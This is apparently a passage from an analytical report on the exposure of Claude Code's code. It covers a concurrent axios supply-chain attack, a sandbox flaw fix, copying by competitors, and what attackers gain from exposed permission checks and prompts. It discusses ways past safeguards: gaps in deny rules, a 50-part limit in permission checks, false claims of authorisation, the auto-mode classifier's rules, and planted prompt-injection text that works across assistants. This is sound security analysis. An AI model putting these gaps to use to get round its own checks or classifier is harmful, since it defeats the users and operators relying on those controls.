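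Another attack on the same day was unrelated to the exposure. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, report that someone added a malicious dependency to two releases of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. They attribute the attack to UNC1069, a group linked to North Korea. The releases were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC on 31 March (VentureBeat gives the end time as 03:29), and Shou posted about Claude Code roughly five hours later.

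VentureBeat warned that people who had installed or updated Claude Code through npm in those hours might have downloaded the malicious version of axios. That could happen only if npm fetched axios separately. Anthropic bundles third-party libraries into the program, and the article doesn't establish whether axios was an exception.

The exposure may also have delayed a security fix. Anthropic says version 2.1.88 fixed the hostname flaw in the sandbox. VentureBeat told readers who stayed on npm to remove that version and go back to 2.1.86, and Abyzov says Anthropic made 2.1.87 the default download again. The debugging file did not make version 2.1.88 more dangerous to run, but people who went back to an older version would have lost the fix. This might explain why Guan says the flaw lasted until version 2.1.90.

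### What competitors could copy

VentureBeat expected competitors to build similar assistants for a fraction of the cost, partly by studying more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands. Some people did start copying. Claw Code was one such effort, and Abyzov announced three rewrites, in Go, Rust and .NET, which he estimated would each take five to twelve months. He planned to base the Rust version on parts of Codex, which OpenAI had released under a licence that allows this.

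It is hard to tell how much the larger companies gained from the exposed code. Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names between April and July, but OpenAI could have found them in Anthropic's user documentation.

Copying can also spread flaws. A rewrite that reproduced the permission checks of version 2.1.88 would include the limit of 50 parts, and its users wouldn't get Anthropic's fix unless its developers noticed the problem themselves.

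### What an attacker gains from a prompt

If a deny rule misses a command, it misses it on every computer with that version and configuration until the user updates, so an attacker who finds the gap in the code can rely on it. A prompt gives an attacker less to rely on. Claude Code's security policy allows testing with clear authorisation, so someone who has read it might claim to be authorised, but the model may still refuse to help.

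The prompt for auto mode's classifier is probably the most useful one to an attacker, because it sets out what to block and what counts as consent. Anthropic lets any user print the default rules anyway, and a company needs to see them before it can sensibly add its own repositories and domains to the trusted list.

Attackers can also succeed without seeing the system prompts, since the text that Zhu and colleagues planted often worked on assistants with quite different prompts. Prompts are difficult to keep secret anyway.

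Exposing a prompt is also easier to recover from than exposing a permission check. If OpenAI learns that attackers are exploiting a sentence in Codex's instructions, it can replace the sentence from its server, but a fix to a permission check protects only the people who install it.

OpenAI, Google and Mistral published prompts as part of their open-source assistants. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them, and said the public could review future changes. Users of coding assistants also have an interest in reviewing prompt changes, because deleting a sentence can change whether the assistant commits code without being asked. Moving Codex's instructions to a server made such reviews harder but did not keep the text from attackers.
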